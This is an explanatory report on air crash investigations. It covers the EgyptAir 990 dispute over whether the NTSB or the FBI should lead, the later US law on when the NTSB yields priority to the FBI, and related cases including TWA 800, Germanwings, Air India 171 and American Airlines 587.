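*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2014 experiment that tested one part of this question. All 2,524 participants, recruited online, received a short, balanced account of the Flight 800 dispute. One group then read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that the government seemed to have censored them. A control group read old recipes.

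Of those who read the unredacted documents, 18 percent leaned towards a conspiracy, compared with 24 percent of those who read documents with apparent redactions and 26 percent of the control group. These redactions cancelled most of the benefit of releasing the documents. In a second experiment, the researchers told readers that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. The redactions still made people more suspicious, but even the redacted documents reduced belief in a conspiracy compared with the recipes the control group read.

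Openness reduced belief in a conspiracy, but almost a fifth of the people who read uncensored documents still leaned towards believing in one. People's general outlook mattered more. In the control group, those inclined to see secret groups behind world events scored 0.67 points higher on a six-point scale of belief in the Flight 800 conspiracy, while redactions added about 0.2 points.

The participants were not a representative sample. They spent about five minutes on the documents and answered immediately, so the benefit may have faded later. But years of conflicting statements, and safety investigators' failure to interview some witnesses, could have a much larger effect than a few blacked-out passages, and the experiment did not test either.

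In June 2022, five days before the families sued, the CIA released its internal article on the crash with the author's name removed. But by 2014, an article with the same title had already appeared on the CIA's website under a named author.

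## Is a crash a crime or an accident when a pilot may have caused it on purpose?

Flight recorders can show what a pilot did without showing why. About two weeks after EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed, the NTSB was ready to hand the case to the FBI because it suspected that a pilot had brought the plane down on purpose. Egypt objected, and the NTSB kept the case.

### Why an American agency investigated an Egyptian plane

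Flight 990 crashed in international waters, about 60 miles south of Nantucket, so American law alone could not settle who would investigate. The international rules come from the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and its Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. Under Article 26 of the treaty, the state where an accident happens must hold an inquiry. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may also take part, according to Indian investigators quoted in The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026).

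Under paragraph 5.3 of Annex 13, the state of registry investigates a crash on the high seas, outside any state's territory, but may delegate all or part of the inquiry to another state that agrees. On 31 October 1999, the day of the crash, the head of Egypt's civil aviation authority faxed the NTSB permission to investigate. The NTSB accepted the next day, according to the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*. Egypt appointed a representative, and its experts joined the NTSB's working groups.

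The Egyptians had expected "a partnership between equals" but often learned the NTSB's views from the press. Paragraph 5.3, as they quoted it, does not require an equal partnership, but their complaint about the press was fair, as events in the third week of November showed.

### Five days in November

Searchers recovered the cockpit voice recorder on Sunday 14 November. On Monday NTSB chairman Jim Hall told FBI director Louis Freeh and the Egyptians that the crash might have been deliberate. Hall later explained his reasons in a statement printed in USIS Washington File's *Air Safety Board Chief Criticizes US and Egyptian Media Coverage* (1999). Under paragraph 5.11 of Annex 13, an investigator who merely suspects "unlawful interference" must immediately alert the security authorities.

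That paragraph required Hall to inform the FBI but not to give it the case. Under the NTSB's manual, a criminal investigation came first only in "obvious cases of sabotage, murder, or other crimes". The evidence against the pilot was strong enough for a warning, but it hardly made the crash an obvious crime. Congress did not write a test for such cases into law until a year later.

News of a possible handoff became public that same day. A source close to the investigation then told reporters that a pilot seemed to have left the cockpit before the autopilot disconnected, and that there was evidence of the two men "working at cross-purposes".

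On Tuesday the White House said it expected the FBI to take over (Simeone, 1999, *Egypt Air Investigation Update*, Voice of America). Egyptian officials protested that there was too little evidence. That evening Hall announced that the decision would wait while more Egyptian experts came to Washington to study the recording.

The Independent's *The mystery of Flight 990 deepens*, apparently printed on Wednesday, reported that the FBI had taken control the day before. The FBI had not taken over, but the paper had probably gone to press before Hall's announcement reached London. It told readers that because the two agencies had been cooperating well, a formal change of control was a "more significant pointer towards sabotage" than it would otherwise have been.

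By Thursday the argument had become diplomatic, with an Egyptian embassy spokesman warning against a rush to judgement. Deputy Attorney General Eric Holder replied that he "would not say anything is contingent upon the approval of the Egyptian government" (Simeone, 1999, *Egypt Air 990*). Yet an Egyptian protest had already delayed the handoff for two days. The same report quoted a crew member as saying in Arabic that he had made his decision and put his fate in God's hands.

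On Friday Hall told reporters that the crash "might, and I emphasize might, be the result of a deliberate act". He said the NTSB, the FBI and Egypt had agreed that more work was needed before the FBI could take the lead. He condemned "a virtual cyclone of speculation" and warned that the quotations in circulation could be "flat out wrong". That day the Associated Press reported that an official had said the sentence about a decision was not on the recording, according to PBS NewsHour's *Rumors About Pilot Are "Flat Wrong"* (1999).

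Hall criticised speculation while confirming the suspicion that prompted it. But he could hardly have denied that suspicion, because the White House had already discussed an FBI takeover in public.

Some people in law enforcement also wanted to slow down. William Baker, who had led the FBI's investigation of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, reminded the bureau of Richard Jewell, the security guard wrongly accused of the Atlanta Olympics bombing. He was speaking to the Los Angeles Times for *Official Suggests Flight 990 Downed by ‘Deliberate Act’*.

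The NTSB never handed the investigation over to the FBI. By 8 December half a dozen FBI agents were in Cairo, interviewing people and checking the cargo list, but the NTSB still officially led. *EgyptAir Sitrep* (Simeone, 1999) reported that law enforcement sources thought an FBI takeover was only a matter of time.

### "Tawakkalt ala Allah"

Suspicion centred on the relief first officer, Gamil El Batouty. In the last two minutes of the recording he said "Tawakkalt ala Allah" eleven times. Translators first rendered this as "I place my fate in the hands of God", and the NTSB later changed it to "I rely on God". In English the first version sounds like a farewell, while the second could be said before an everyday task such as driving.

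The Egyptian Delegation (2000) supported the second reading with a letter from the Sheikh of Al-Azhar, one of the highest authorities in Sunni Islam, who wrote that ordinary Egyptians use the phrase when they leave home or begin work. The sentence about having made a decision does not appear in the account of the final minutes in the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP* (2002). The most incriminating words in the press that week had apparently never been spoken, and that alone justified the deferral.

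The corrected translation does not clear Batouty, since a person might say "I rely on God" before doing almost anything. The NTSB gave more weight to when and how he said it. He first said it 74 seconds before the dive, when neither recorder showed anything wrong with the plane. The delegation argued that repeating it showed he was in danger, as an English speaker might keep saying "Oh my God". That could explain the nine times he said it after the dive began, but not the two times before.

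His voice showed no significant rise in stress either, but the captain's pitch was about 65 percent higher when he pleaded for help with the controls than in routine flight.

### The last two minutes

Long flights carry a second crew to relieve the first. At EgyptAir the relief pilots usually took over after three or four hours, but Batouty asked to take over about 20 minutes after take-off. The first officer on duty objected, then agreed. A few minutes later the captain went to the toilet.

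The table lists the main events the NTSB reconstructed from the recorders. The elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:48:18 | The cockpit door operates as the captain leaves |
| 1:48:40 | Batouty first says "I rely on God" |
| 1:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 1:49:53 | The throttles move to idle |
| 1:49:54 | Both elevators move nose-down, and the plane dives from 33,000 feet |
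| 1:50:06 | The captain, returning, asks "What's happening?" |
| 1:50:15 | Both elevators begin to move in the nose-up direction |
| 1:50:21 | The elevators split, the left moving nose-up and the right nose-down |
| 1:50:21–23 | The levers that control fuel to both engines move to cutoff |
| 1:50:24–27 | The throttles move to full and the speedbrakes open. The captain asks whether Batouty has shut the engines |
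| 1:50:31–37 | The captain repeatedly says "Pull with me" |
| 1:50:38 | The voice recording ends |

The throttles are the best evidence that Batouty started the dive. They moved to idle just before the elevators moved, so he was not reacting to a dive that had already begun. They also moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, and further back than it could, so someone must have pulled them by hand. The autopilot would also have sounded a warning unless a pilot had disconnected it manually.

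The NTSB attributed the split elevators to the captain, on the left, pulling up while Batouty was still pushing down. The two elevators normally move together, but if the pilots push and pull hard enough against each other, each elevator follows the control column on its own side. With the engines off, the plane climbed back to about 25,000 feet before its final fall.

Egypt disputed that Batouty had been alone in the cockpit. Its delegation pointed to three syllables, recorded ten seconds before he first said "I rely on God", that four Arabic speakers thought resembled "control it". The NTSB's analysis found two characteristics of the voice closer to Batouty's than to the other voices it tested. More persuasively, the NTSB added that another pilot was unlikely to have stayed silent as the dive began.

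### Could the elevators have failed?

Three hydraulic actuators move each elevator on a 767. Egypt's investigators argued that two of the three on the right elevator might have failed together. They could not confirm this, but Learmount, in Flight International, quotes them as writing that it "must be considered as a plausible cause of the accident".

They had some physical evidence. Rivets had sheared on two recovered bellcranks, levers that pass the pilot's commands to the right elevator's actuators, and a pin inside one actuator had broken. The NTSB thought the impact or the salvage had probably sheared the rivets, and it found no marks of a jam in the actuator. But it admitted that the wreckage alone could not show whether an actuator had jammed or lost its connection.

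The flight data were more useful. The NTSB ruled out all but four possible mechanical failures because the others were too unlike the recorded data, then tested those four in detail. Each required two faults at once. In three of them, two of the right elevator's actuators jammed or lost their connections. The right elevator would then have swung to about 6 degrees nose-down and stayed near the limit set by its one working actuator. On Flight 990, the right elevator moved only 3.8 degrees at first, and the left moved 3.4 degrees. Both later came up together, which a failed elevator could not have done.

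In the fourth case, a control cable both jammed and broke. One version matched only the first few seconds of the dive.

Even a real failure need not have destroyed the plane. Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the FAA and the NTSB tried the failures in a simulator and regained control every time. The Egyptian Delegation had itself reported in April 2000 that the aircraft was recoverable "in all cases". A broken elevator might explain why the nose dropped, but not why an experienced instructor made no attempt to raise it, which Egypt never convincingly explained.

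Egypt's stronger technical objection concerned the split, when the left and right elevators moved in opposite directions. Boeing had no validated data for the 767 above Mach 0.91, and the plane was flying faster than that when the split occurred. EgyptAir thought the right elevator might have come off, or that unusual airflow might have moved it. The lack of data leaves some room for doubt that a struggle at the controls caused the split. It does not help Egypt explain the start of the dive, which happened at lower speeds where flight tests had confirmed Boeing's data.

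Egypt also suggested that Batouty might have dived to avoid another object, but the NTSB found no sign of one. By Egypt's count, the Americans had refused eight of its 18 requests for radar data because the material was classified, so the Egyptians could not check this finding themselves.

The rest of Egypt's case was about Batouty's character. A psychiatrist who interviewed his family and friends found no sign of depression. Batouty was bringing home two tyres for the family car, and his son was to marry in two months. The delegation added that a suicidal pilot would have locked the cockpit door, pushed the throttles forward and used more of the elevators' range. These last points are guesses about how a pilot would kill himself. The evidence about his life is more serious, but it concerns his possible motive and doesn't show who moved the controls.

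### A cause without a motive

The NTSB adopted its finding on 13 March 2002. It said the probable cause was that the plane had left normal cruise flight and hit the ocean "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs", and that the reason for the officer's actions "was not determined".

The finding does not use the words "suicide" or "deliberate", although the analysis behind it makes an innocent explanation very unlikely. A prosecutor bringing a murder charge would also have had to prove intent.

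Egypt objected that the NTSB was blaming a man without offering a motive. Learmount wrote in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the two countries' conclusions were "completely at odds".

### What the NTSB's lead gained and lost

Keeping the case with the NTSB gave the mechanical theory a proper test. Egyptian experts sat on every working group for 18 months and could press for more simulator sessions and laboratory work. They said they often had to, and that nobody examined the rivets or actuators under a microscope until one of them insisted in January 2000. FBI investigators concentrating on Batouty would have had even less reason to examine those parts.

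The work on the rivets also made other planes safer. In June 2000 Egypt took its concerns directly to the FAA. Tests then showed that a routine check required every 400 flying hours could miss a sheared bellcrank. The FAA ordered inspections of 767s that August and stricter ones the following March. In its formal response, attached to the NTSB's report, Egypt complained that the NTSB should have found the problem itself. The defect was real, but the flight data show that it did not cause this crash.

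The investigation did not establish a motive, but it is unclear that the FBI would have found one if it had led. Its agents were already asking questions in Cairo, and the suspect was dead. Egypt claimed in its response that the FBI had looked into Batouty's background and found no evidence of a crime or a suicide.

According to Egypt, the NTSB added raw FBI reports containing anonymous allegations about Batouty to its public docket days before opening it. If that is right, the NTSB handled the material badly. Batouty's family had no chance to challenge the people who made the allegations, as a defence lawyer could have at a trial, and the NTSB reached no conclusion about motive that might have justified publishing them.

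Having the NTSB lead the investigation did not prevent leaks either. According to Egypt, the public began to believe the "suicide theory" in the first two days after the recorders were recovered, before any working group had produced a transcript.

### Germanwings and Air India

Germanwings Flight 9525 hit a mountainside in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. The first official to explain the crash was Brice Robin, the public prosecutor in Marseille. He announced two days later that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked the captain out and deliberately flown the plane down. He relied largely on the cockpit recording, because searchers did not find the flight data recorder until 2 April.

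The data recorder supported Robin's conclusion, and a year later France's accident investigators also concluded that Lubitz had planned the crash. But Robin had unusually clear evidence, because the voice recording captured the captain trying to break down the door. If a prosecutor had spoken two days after Flight 990's voice recorder was recovered, he would have relied on a bad translation.

The inquiry into Air India Flight 171 has taken much longer. The Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. A month later, a preliminary report showed that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" moments before the crash (Rose and Lewis, 2025, *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off*, NPR). India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) leads the investigation because the crash happened in India, and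 the NTSB is helping.

Within weeks, the press reported American officials' early view that the cockpit recording pointed to the captain. The AAIB replied that it was too early for definite conclusions. The NTSB itself called the media reports premature, according to *Air India crash* (Godbole, 2025).

The captain's father sued after officials visited his home and, he said, implied that his son had cut off the fuel. He and other petitioners want India's Supreme Court to oversee an independent investigation. The AAIB opposes this, arguing that the inquiry already follows an international treaty (Shrivastava, *Air India Crash*, 2026).

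In a July 2026 court filing, the AAIB disclosed that it had conducted a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, but did not say whose. It also complained that stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to *Air India Crash Probe Enters Final Stages After Cockpit Recorder, Psychology Reviews* (Ganapavaram and Chaturvedi, 2026). If so, the leaks have made it harder to find out whether the pilots were to blame.

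Later that month the Indian government said investigators had found nothing wrong with the fuel switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The government promised to give the court a draft report in a sealed cover in early October. Other participating states normally get 30 days to comment on a draft, a period that can be extended to 60, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

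On 18 November 2026 the government told the court that the inquiry was in its final stages. A lawyer for the petitioners said the final report was still not public (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*).

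## What does US law now say about when the NTSB must yield to the FBI?

The NTSB must give up its priority to the FBI when the Attorney General decides that an intentional crime may have caused an accident. Congress created this rule in November 2000, partly because of the dispute over TWA Flight 800. If the rule had existed in 1996, the FBI could probably have lawfully taken charge of that investigation on the first morning.

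### What the NTSB asked for

In 1999 the NTSB asked Congress to state that its investigations came first even when someone had destroyed the vehicle on purpose. It cited Flight 800, where nobody knew at first whether the destruction was deliberate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), most of the NTSB's recent major aviation investigations had run in parallel with criminal ones. Any compromise between the agencies could "depend on the circumstances and personalities involved", which was also true of the Flight 800 investigation.

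Congress granted part of the request by defining "accident" to include the destruction of a vehicle whether or not the event that started it was accidental. A bombed airliner therefore counts as an accident, and the NTSB begins with priority over the FBI. The definition rules out the FBI's argument after Flight 800 that Congress never meant to put a safety agency ahead of the police in a case of sabotage.

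But the same act added an exception, which the NTSB and the FBI had negotiated. The House committee wanted the NTSB to keep "a lead role in all future airline accident investigations", yet it approved a bill that takes the lead from the NTSB in the cases most likely to cause a dispute. The committee expected the changes mostly to confirm existing practice, which may fit the relaxed cooperation Tobin remembered from before 1996 but hardly fits the Flight 800 investigation.

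### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under section 1131(a)(2) of the U.S. Code, the decisions run in this order:

1. The NTSB starts with priority over other federal investigations of an aircraft accident. The same goes for the railroad, pipeline and highway accidents it investigates, but not for major marine casualties.
2. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and tells the NTSB, the NTSB must consult that agency and take the necessary steps to preserve the evidence. The NTSB keeps its priority.
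3. The Attorney General consults the NTSB's chairman and decides whether the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act "may have" caused the accident.
4. If the Attorney General decides that they do and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must relinquish priority to the FBI.
5. The NTSB may carry on with its own investigation, and both agencies must still exchange appropriate information in good time.

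The Attorney General's test is easy to meet, because a crime does not have to be certain or even the most likely explanation. In 1999, the NTSB's own manual still required an obvious crime. But the new test seems to require some positive sign of a crime. Being unable to rule out a bomb should not be enough, because investigators can rarely rule one out when an airliner disappears over the sea.

The NTSB chairman has a right to give an opinion but cannot veto the Attorney General's decision. The Attorney General also runs the department that includes the FBI, so the official who decides which agency has priority has a stake in the outcome. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the Attorney General can see intelligence that the NTSB cannot, and a Cabinet-level decision is at least harder to make by default than one agents make by arriving at the scene first.

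The NTSB has sometimes described the threshold loosely. In slides from September 2022, it wrote that it assumes an aviation crash is an accident unless evidence indicates otherwise, and that law enforcement takes the lead if the evidence "indicates intentional criminal act" (NTSB, 2022). This wording omits "may have", so it sounds like a higher bar than the one Congress set.

The amendment's duty to preserve evidence has received less attention than the handoff, but it may be more useful. A federal agency only has to suspect a crime to trigger it. In the Flight 800 hangar, for example, FBI chemists could have used it to keep oil off the metal they wanted to swab, while the NTSB continued to run the hangar. The House bill would have let any law enforcement agency trigger the duty, but the final text limits this to federal agencies, so the Suffolk County police could not have triggered it alone.

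### What the NTSB gives up

The statute does not explain what priority means in practice, but an NTSB regulation, 49 CFR 831.5, provides much of the detail. According to the text published by FindLaw, the NTSB has the first right to access wreckage and information and to interview the witnesses it considers relevant. It also keeps sole control of testing and expects other federal agencies to coordinate with its investigator-in-charge and avoid interfering.

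In 2014 the NTSB proposed a stricter version of the regulation, under which employees of other federal agencies would contact its investigator-in-charge before questioning a witness or gathering records. The Department of Transportation objected that priority did not give the NTSB "advance approval" over other agencies' work. The NTSB kept its claim to priority, but its *Investigation Procedures* (2017), which explains the final regulation, records that it then redrafted the section to follow the statute more closely.

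In July 1996 a rule like this would have given the NTSB good grounds to question the Flight 800 witnesses itself, at least until the FBI took over. It would have helped less with the ATF report, because although the regulation requires federal agencies to exchange information, the NTSB also promises not to ask routinely for enforcement records. The House committee had wanted the NTSB to have "full and immediate access" to whatever a parallel criminal inquiry found, but Congress kept the older, weaker wording, which covers only "appropriate" information.

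The regulation makes an exception for suspected crimes but does not explain how its other provisions work after the NTSB hands over priority. The right of first access presumably passes to the FBI, since the NTSB treats that right as the main thing priority confers. Control over testing is less clear. Under a separate section of the law, "only the Board" may decide how its tests are done, and the NTSB keeps its authority to continue investigating after the handoff. Yet neither provision clearly prevents the FBI from cutting a fracture surface before an NTSB metallurgist has looked at it. Tobin avoided that problem by refusing to cut 1,000 samples from the 747, but a future FBI metallurgist might not refuse.

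The amendment leaves the NTSB much of its authority on paper, and would not have stopped it from sending its fuel-tank recommendations in December 1996. But the NTSB may do much less in practice once the FBI has priority. The crash site then becomes a crime scene, with much tighter limits on access and the release of information, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization Act of 2003* (2003). After a transfer, the NTSB serves as an expert resource for the criminal investigation, according to its 2022 slides. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave the FBI technical help and did not publish its own findings of probable cause.

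The FBI keeps a "Fly-Team" on 24-hour alert, and the team's leader has the same title as the NTSB's, investigator-in-charge. Since both inquiries can continue after a handoff, people at the scene may have to deal with two investigators-in-charge.

Congress later allowed responsibility for helping victims' families to move to the FBI as well. The NTSB had asked for this after September 11, arguing that the agency controlling the site and the information should also be the one talking to relatives. The 2003 act required the NTSB to keep assisting the lead agency with this as far as possible.

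### The agreement Congress ordered twice

The statute is short and does not specify who guards a hangar, who develops the film or who keeps the evidence log, so the NTSB and the FBI must work that out. Their 1977 agreement was the obvious place to do it, and in November 2000 Congress gave them a year to revise it.

The agencies seem to have missed the deadline. In May 2003 the Senate committee still described the 1977 memorandum as the one that needed revision, and that December Congress again ordered a revision, this time also demanding a copy for two of its committees. The second order concerned the new rules on family assistance, so it alone does not prove that the agencies had ignored the first. But Congress would hardly have called the agreement "their 1977 agreement" if a newer one had replaced it.

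The NTSB and the FBI had some agreement in force by 2005. The NTSB's *2005 Annual Report* lists the FBI among the agencies with which the NTSB shares memoranda of understanding, and describes these as supporting both investigations and family assistance. The report gives no date or terms, so it is unclear whether the agencies had finally revised the 1977 document or what a revision changed, even though the agreement was meant to tell people in advance who would do what.

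There is better evidence that the two agencies trained together. In November 2004 the NTSB held a three-day course that covered how victim assistance differs between an accident and a crime. In August 2005 it ran a five-day course for the FBI's Evidence Response Teams, with sessions on the party system, on "Accident vs. crime" and on the agencies' memoranda. Hughes had complained that most of the evidence teams at Calverton knew little forensic science. The 2005 course would not have fixed that, because it concentrated on how the NTSB works, but agents would have learned from it why a Boeing engineer might be at the wreckage.

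The NTSB held the courses at its training centre in Ashburn, Virginia, where it also used the reconstructed Flight 800 for teaching.

### Flights 800 and 990 under the present rule

The table applies the Attorney General's test to what investigators knew 1, 15 and 90 days after each crash.

| Date | What investigators knew | Would the test be met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TWA 800, day 1 (18 July 1996) | An explosion without a distress call, and witnesses who described rising flares | Probably |
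| TWA 800, day 15 (1 August 1996) | Hundreds more interviews, many about a streak of light, with most of the aircraft still under water | Probably |
| TWA 800, day 90 (15 October 1996) | Traces of explosives, but no bomb damage on the metal and a possible innocent source for the traces | Doubtful |
| EgyptAir 990, day 1 (1 November 1999) | A sudden crash, with no voice recording yet | No |
| EgyptAir 990, day 15 (15 November 1999) | A cockpit recording that made the NTSB's chairman suspect a deliberate act | Probably |
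| EgyptAir 990, day 90 (29 January 2000) | A less incriminating translation, and mechanical theories that still needed testing | Arguably |

Under the current law, the witnesses' reports and the Yousef trial would have given the Attorney General reasonable grounds to hand the investigation to the FBI on the morning after Flight 800 exploded. Schiliro's argument that even a 10 percent chance of an attack justified immediate action fits the law's words "may have" well. Senator Grassley's charge that the FBI "commandeered" the inquiry would then have failed legally, but his complaints about lost photographs and missing lists would have been just as valid.

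By mid-October the case for handing the investigation to the FBI was much weaker, because even the FBI's bomb technicians agreed with Tobin. A cautious Attorney General could still have pointed out that the NTSB itself had not ruled out a bomb or missile. The decision could therefore depend heavily on when it was made.

Under the rule, nobody would have had to decide whether the crash of Flight 990 was an obvious crime, the issue that held up the handoff in November 1999. The Attorney General would have had to consult only the NTSB's chairman, not Egypt, even though the NTSB was investigating with Egypt's permission. An Attorney General could still have waited for a better translation, because the law does not require a quick decision.

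The rule also doesn't change the difference in size between the agencies. The NTSB had 368 employees in the 1997 budget year, according to the House committee, fewer than the agents the FBI put on Flight 800. Even if the Attorney General had refused a handoff, the FBI might still have ended up running the hangar. But the NTSB's chairman could at least have asked whether the Attorney General had notified the NTSB of a determination.

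### No deadline and no way back

The law sets no deadline for the Attorney General's decision. The NTSB keeps its priority in the meantime, but people at the scene may not know for how long. Some delay is useful when the first evidence is unreliable, as Flight 990 showed, so a strict deadline could do more harm than good. A milder remedy would be to require an explanation of where the decision stands every month or so. Since 2024, Congress has required something similar for late accident reports. When a report takes more than two years, the NTSB must tell two committees why and then update them every 90 days.

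A more serious gap is that the law has no procedure for returning priority to the NTSB. If the Attorney General had transferred priority for Flight 800 to the FBI in July 1996, the bureau could have kept it until it closed its case sixteen months later, more than a year after its own chief metallurgist had stopped believing in a bomb. The NTSB's chairman could have asked the Attorney General to reverse the decision, but the law would not have required an answer. Presumably the FBI can give priority back voluntarily, but that leaves the decision to the agency that is still looking for a crime.

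### Crimes without an intention to crash

The phrase "intentional criminal act" could cover a mechanic who signs for an inspection he never did, if the part he skipped then fails in flight. He broke the law on purpose but did not mean to crash the plane, and the phrase requires only the act to be intentional. The House committee probably meant something narrower, because it wrote about "intentional destruction". The narrower reading also makes more sense, because other aircraft may have missed the same inspection and finding them quickly is the NTSB's job.

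On that reading, the FBI could investigate the mechanic while the NTSB kept priority. But priority might not help the NTSB much. In *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation complained that court orders had prevented the NTSB from testing critical components, and that investigators had been unable to interview transport operators as litigation increased. The committee cited the ValuJet crash in Florida, a Fine Air cargo crash and a collision at a railway crossing in Indiana. In the ValuJet case, prosecutors charged a maintenance company, rather than a saboteur, over the oxygen generators that had fed the fire.

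The amendment did little about such cases. Priority over other federal agencies does not bind a court or a state prosecutor, and it cannot make a frightened witness talk. In May 2024 Congress dealt with a small part of the problem by requiring the NTSB and the states to coordinate on highway accidents so that both have timely access to the information they need, including for a state's criminal inquiries. There is no similar provision for aircraft.

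### The Baltimore bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six road workers. The NTSB opened a safety investigation, and on 15 April FBI agents boarded the ship as part of a criminal inquiry.

The rule does not apply to the Dali case because it was a major marine casualty, so the NTSB had no statutory priority over the FBI to give up. Neither the duty to preserve evidence when a federal agency suspects a crime nor 49 CFR 831.5 covers marine casualties. The NTSB asked for priority in marine investigations in 1999, but Congress declined, and the Coast Guard generally kept it. The NTSB and the Coast Guard settled their differences in a September 2002 agreement, which does not set priority between the NTSB and the FBI.

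If the same facts had involved an aircraft, the NTSB would probably have kept the lead, since nothing pointed to a deliberate collision. A criminal inquiry was still reasonable, because federal law makes it a crime for a ship's officers to cause a death through negligence, even if they meant no harm.

The two inquiries therefore ran in parallel, with no statutory rule on which came first. In November 2025 the NTSB traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire. The FBI's presence had not prevented that finding, but no one had needed to decide whether the ship was the scene of an attack.

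## How was terrorism discounted within hours of the American Airlines Flight 587 crash?

On 12 November 2001, officials played down terrorism mainly because they had found no sign of it. They had little positive evidence of an accident when the NTSB's chairwoman, Marion Blakey, said early that afternoon that the crash was an accident. She was right, but the engines, which drew most of the early suspicion, had not failed.

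### The first day

The Airbus A300 took off from Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo at about 9:14 a.m. and crashed two minutes later in Belle Harbor, Queens. The surrounding area had lost scores of people in the World Trade Center two months earlier. One engine landed in Eileen McKeon's kitchen. In CNN's *Interview of George Black, NTSB Investigator* (2001), she said she thought "they were coming to get us again".

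The authorities at first prepared for another attack. They closed the region's airports, bridges and tunnels, and fighter jets patrolled overhead. Senior officials considered closing airports nationwide but had rejected the idea by noon, according to CNN's *White House Press Briefing Addresses American Airlines Crash* (2001). PBS NewsHour's *Plane Crashes in New York* (2001) reported that most major bridges and tunnels, along with LaGuardia and Newark airports, had reopened by mid-afternoon, while Kennedy was accepting arrivals but not departures.

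The table lists the main statements alongside what officials knew when they made them. Its sources are Fournier's *Officials say no evidence of terrorism in NY crash* (2001), a White House briefing transcript (2001), CNN's *NTSB Press Conference; Flight Data Recorder Found* (2001) and AP's *American Airlines passenger jet crashes after takeoff in New York* (2001).

| Time | What officials said | What they knew |
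| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10:15 a.m. | No indication of an attack, but it "certainly can't be ruled out" | The pilots had reported no trouble, and agencies were still reviewing recent intelligence |
| About 11:15 a.m. | The NTSB is the lead agency | The FBI believed there had been an explosion on board but did not know the cause |
| 12:08 p.m. | The White House has "not ruled anything in, not ruled anything out" | No credible threats, no unusual radio calls and no recorder yet |
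| Soon after 1:18 p.m. | Blakey: "all information we have currently is that this is an accident" | Searchers had found one recorder, but the NTSB had not yet played it and was still checking the passenger list |
| Evening | Blakey: "Everything points to an accident" | A first listen to the cockpit recording had revealed nothing suspicious, and the tail fin had turned up in Jamaica Bay, away from the main wreckage |

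The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, warned reporters that first reports are the most likely to change, and one of Blakey's soon did. She announced that searchers had found the flight data recorder, but by evening it was clear that they had found the cockpit voice recorder and were still looking for the data recorder.

### No evidence of terrorism, or evidence of an accident?

Blakey's early statement claimed more than her information supported. The Independent's *Alarm over terrorism subsides as clues lead to accident* reported that the FBI's first review of intelligence had found no credible threat, but attacks can come without warning. The absence of a distress call proved little, since a bomb can silence a crew as suddenly as a structural failure can. Engine parts lay some distance from the crater, which was consistent with either an attack or an accident, and the maintenance records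 showed no specific problem.

Airport security measures could not rule out a bomb either. On international flights, airlines matched each checked bag to a passenger but did not have to screen it. CNN's *American Airlines Flight 587 Crashes Into Queens Neighborhood After JFK Takeoff* (2001) pointed out that bag matching would not have stopped a bomber who was willing to die. Moments after Blakey's briefing, the aviation journalist Jim McKenna told CNN that there was "absolutely no way to tell" whether the crash was an accident.

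An unnamed senior official quoted in *Fleischer* (Fournier, 2001) was more accurate, saying that the crash did not look like terrorism but that "we can't reach a firm conclusion yet". Blakey could have said the same and still reassured people. AIN's *New NTSB boss copes with crises in an edgier world* (2008), a 2002 interview posted online later, credits her frequent briefings with calming a nervous public.

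By evening she had better grounds for discounting terrorism. George Black, an NTSB member, said the next morning that the cockpit recording contained no unknown voices, according to DW's *Plane Crash Was an Accident* (2001). This was good evidence against a hijacking but weaker evidence against a bomb in the hold.

A week after the crash, the NTSB had a complete transcript, including background noises, with no indication of a bomb. In AP's *Crash looking more like accident* (2001), Blakey now said separately that there was evidence pointing towards an accident and that there was still nothing pointing to terrorism.

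### Why did naming the NTSB sound like a verdict?

Many journalists treated the choice of lead agency as evidence about the cause. AP reported that the choice indicated the authorities had no information pointing to anything but a mechanical malfunction. The CNN anchor Aaron Brown called it "a very clear sign from the government". When a reporter asked Fleischer whether it meant the crash was an accident, he declined to draw that conclusion.

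Fleischer was right, because under the 2000 amendment the NTSB leads until the Attorney General decides otherwise. The agency would have led even if nobody had known anything about the cause.

Blakey added to the confusion by saying that the NTSB was leading the investigation "because" the available information pointed to an accident. Reporters were inferring an accident from the NTSB's lead, so her explanation made the reasoning circular, and neither she nor the reporters gave the public any independent evidence.

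The choice was somewhat informative, because officials had made the opposite one two months earlier. Carol Carmody, an NTSB member, recalled in a speech published by the NTSB that when the second plane hit the World Trade Center, she realised the board was unlikely to lead the investigation. She told the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, that the NTSB would help in any way it could. But the second impact on September 11 had made it obvious that a crime had taken place, and officials had no such clear evidence about the cause of the Flight 587 crash in the first two hours.

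### The engines

It was reasonable at first to suspect the engines. By noon CNN had spoken to ten witnesses, most of whom described fire coming from an engine. Both engines had fallen off before the aircraft hit the ground. In March the FAA had told airlines to inspect engines of that type for cracks that could make a turbine disc fly apart. Governor George Pataki also said the pilot might have dumped fuel, which suggested that the pilot had noticed a mechanical problem.

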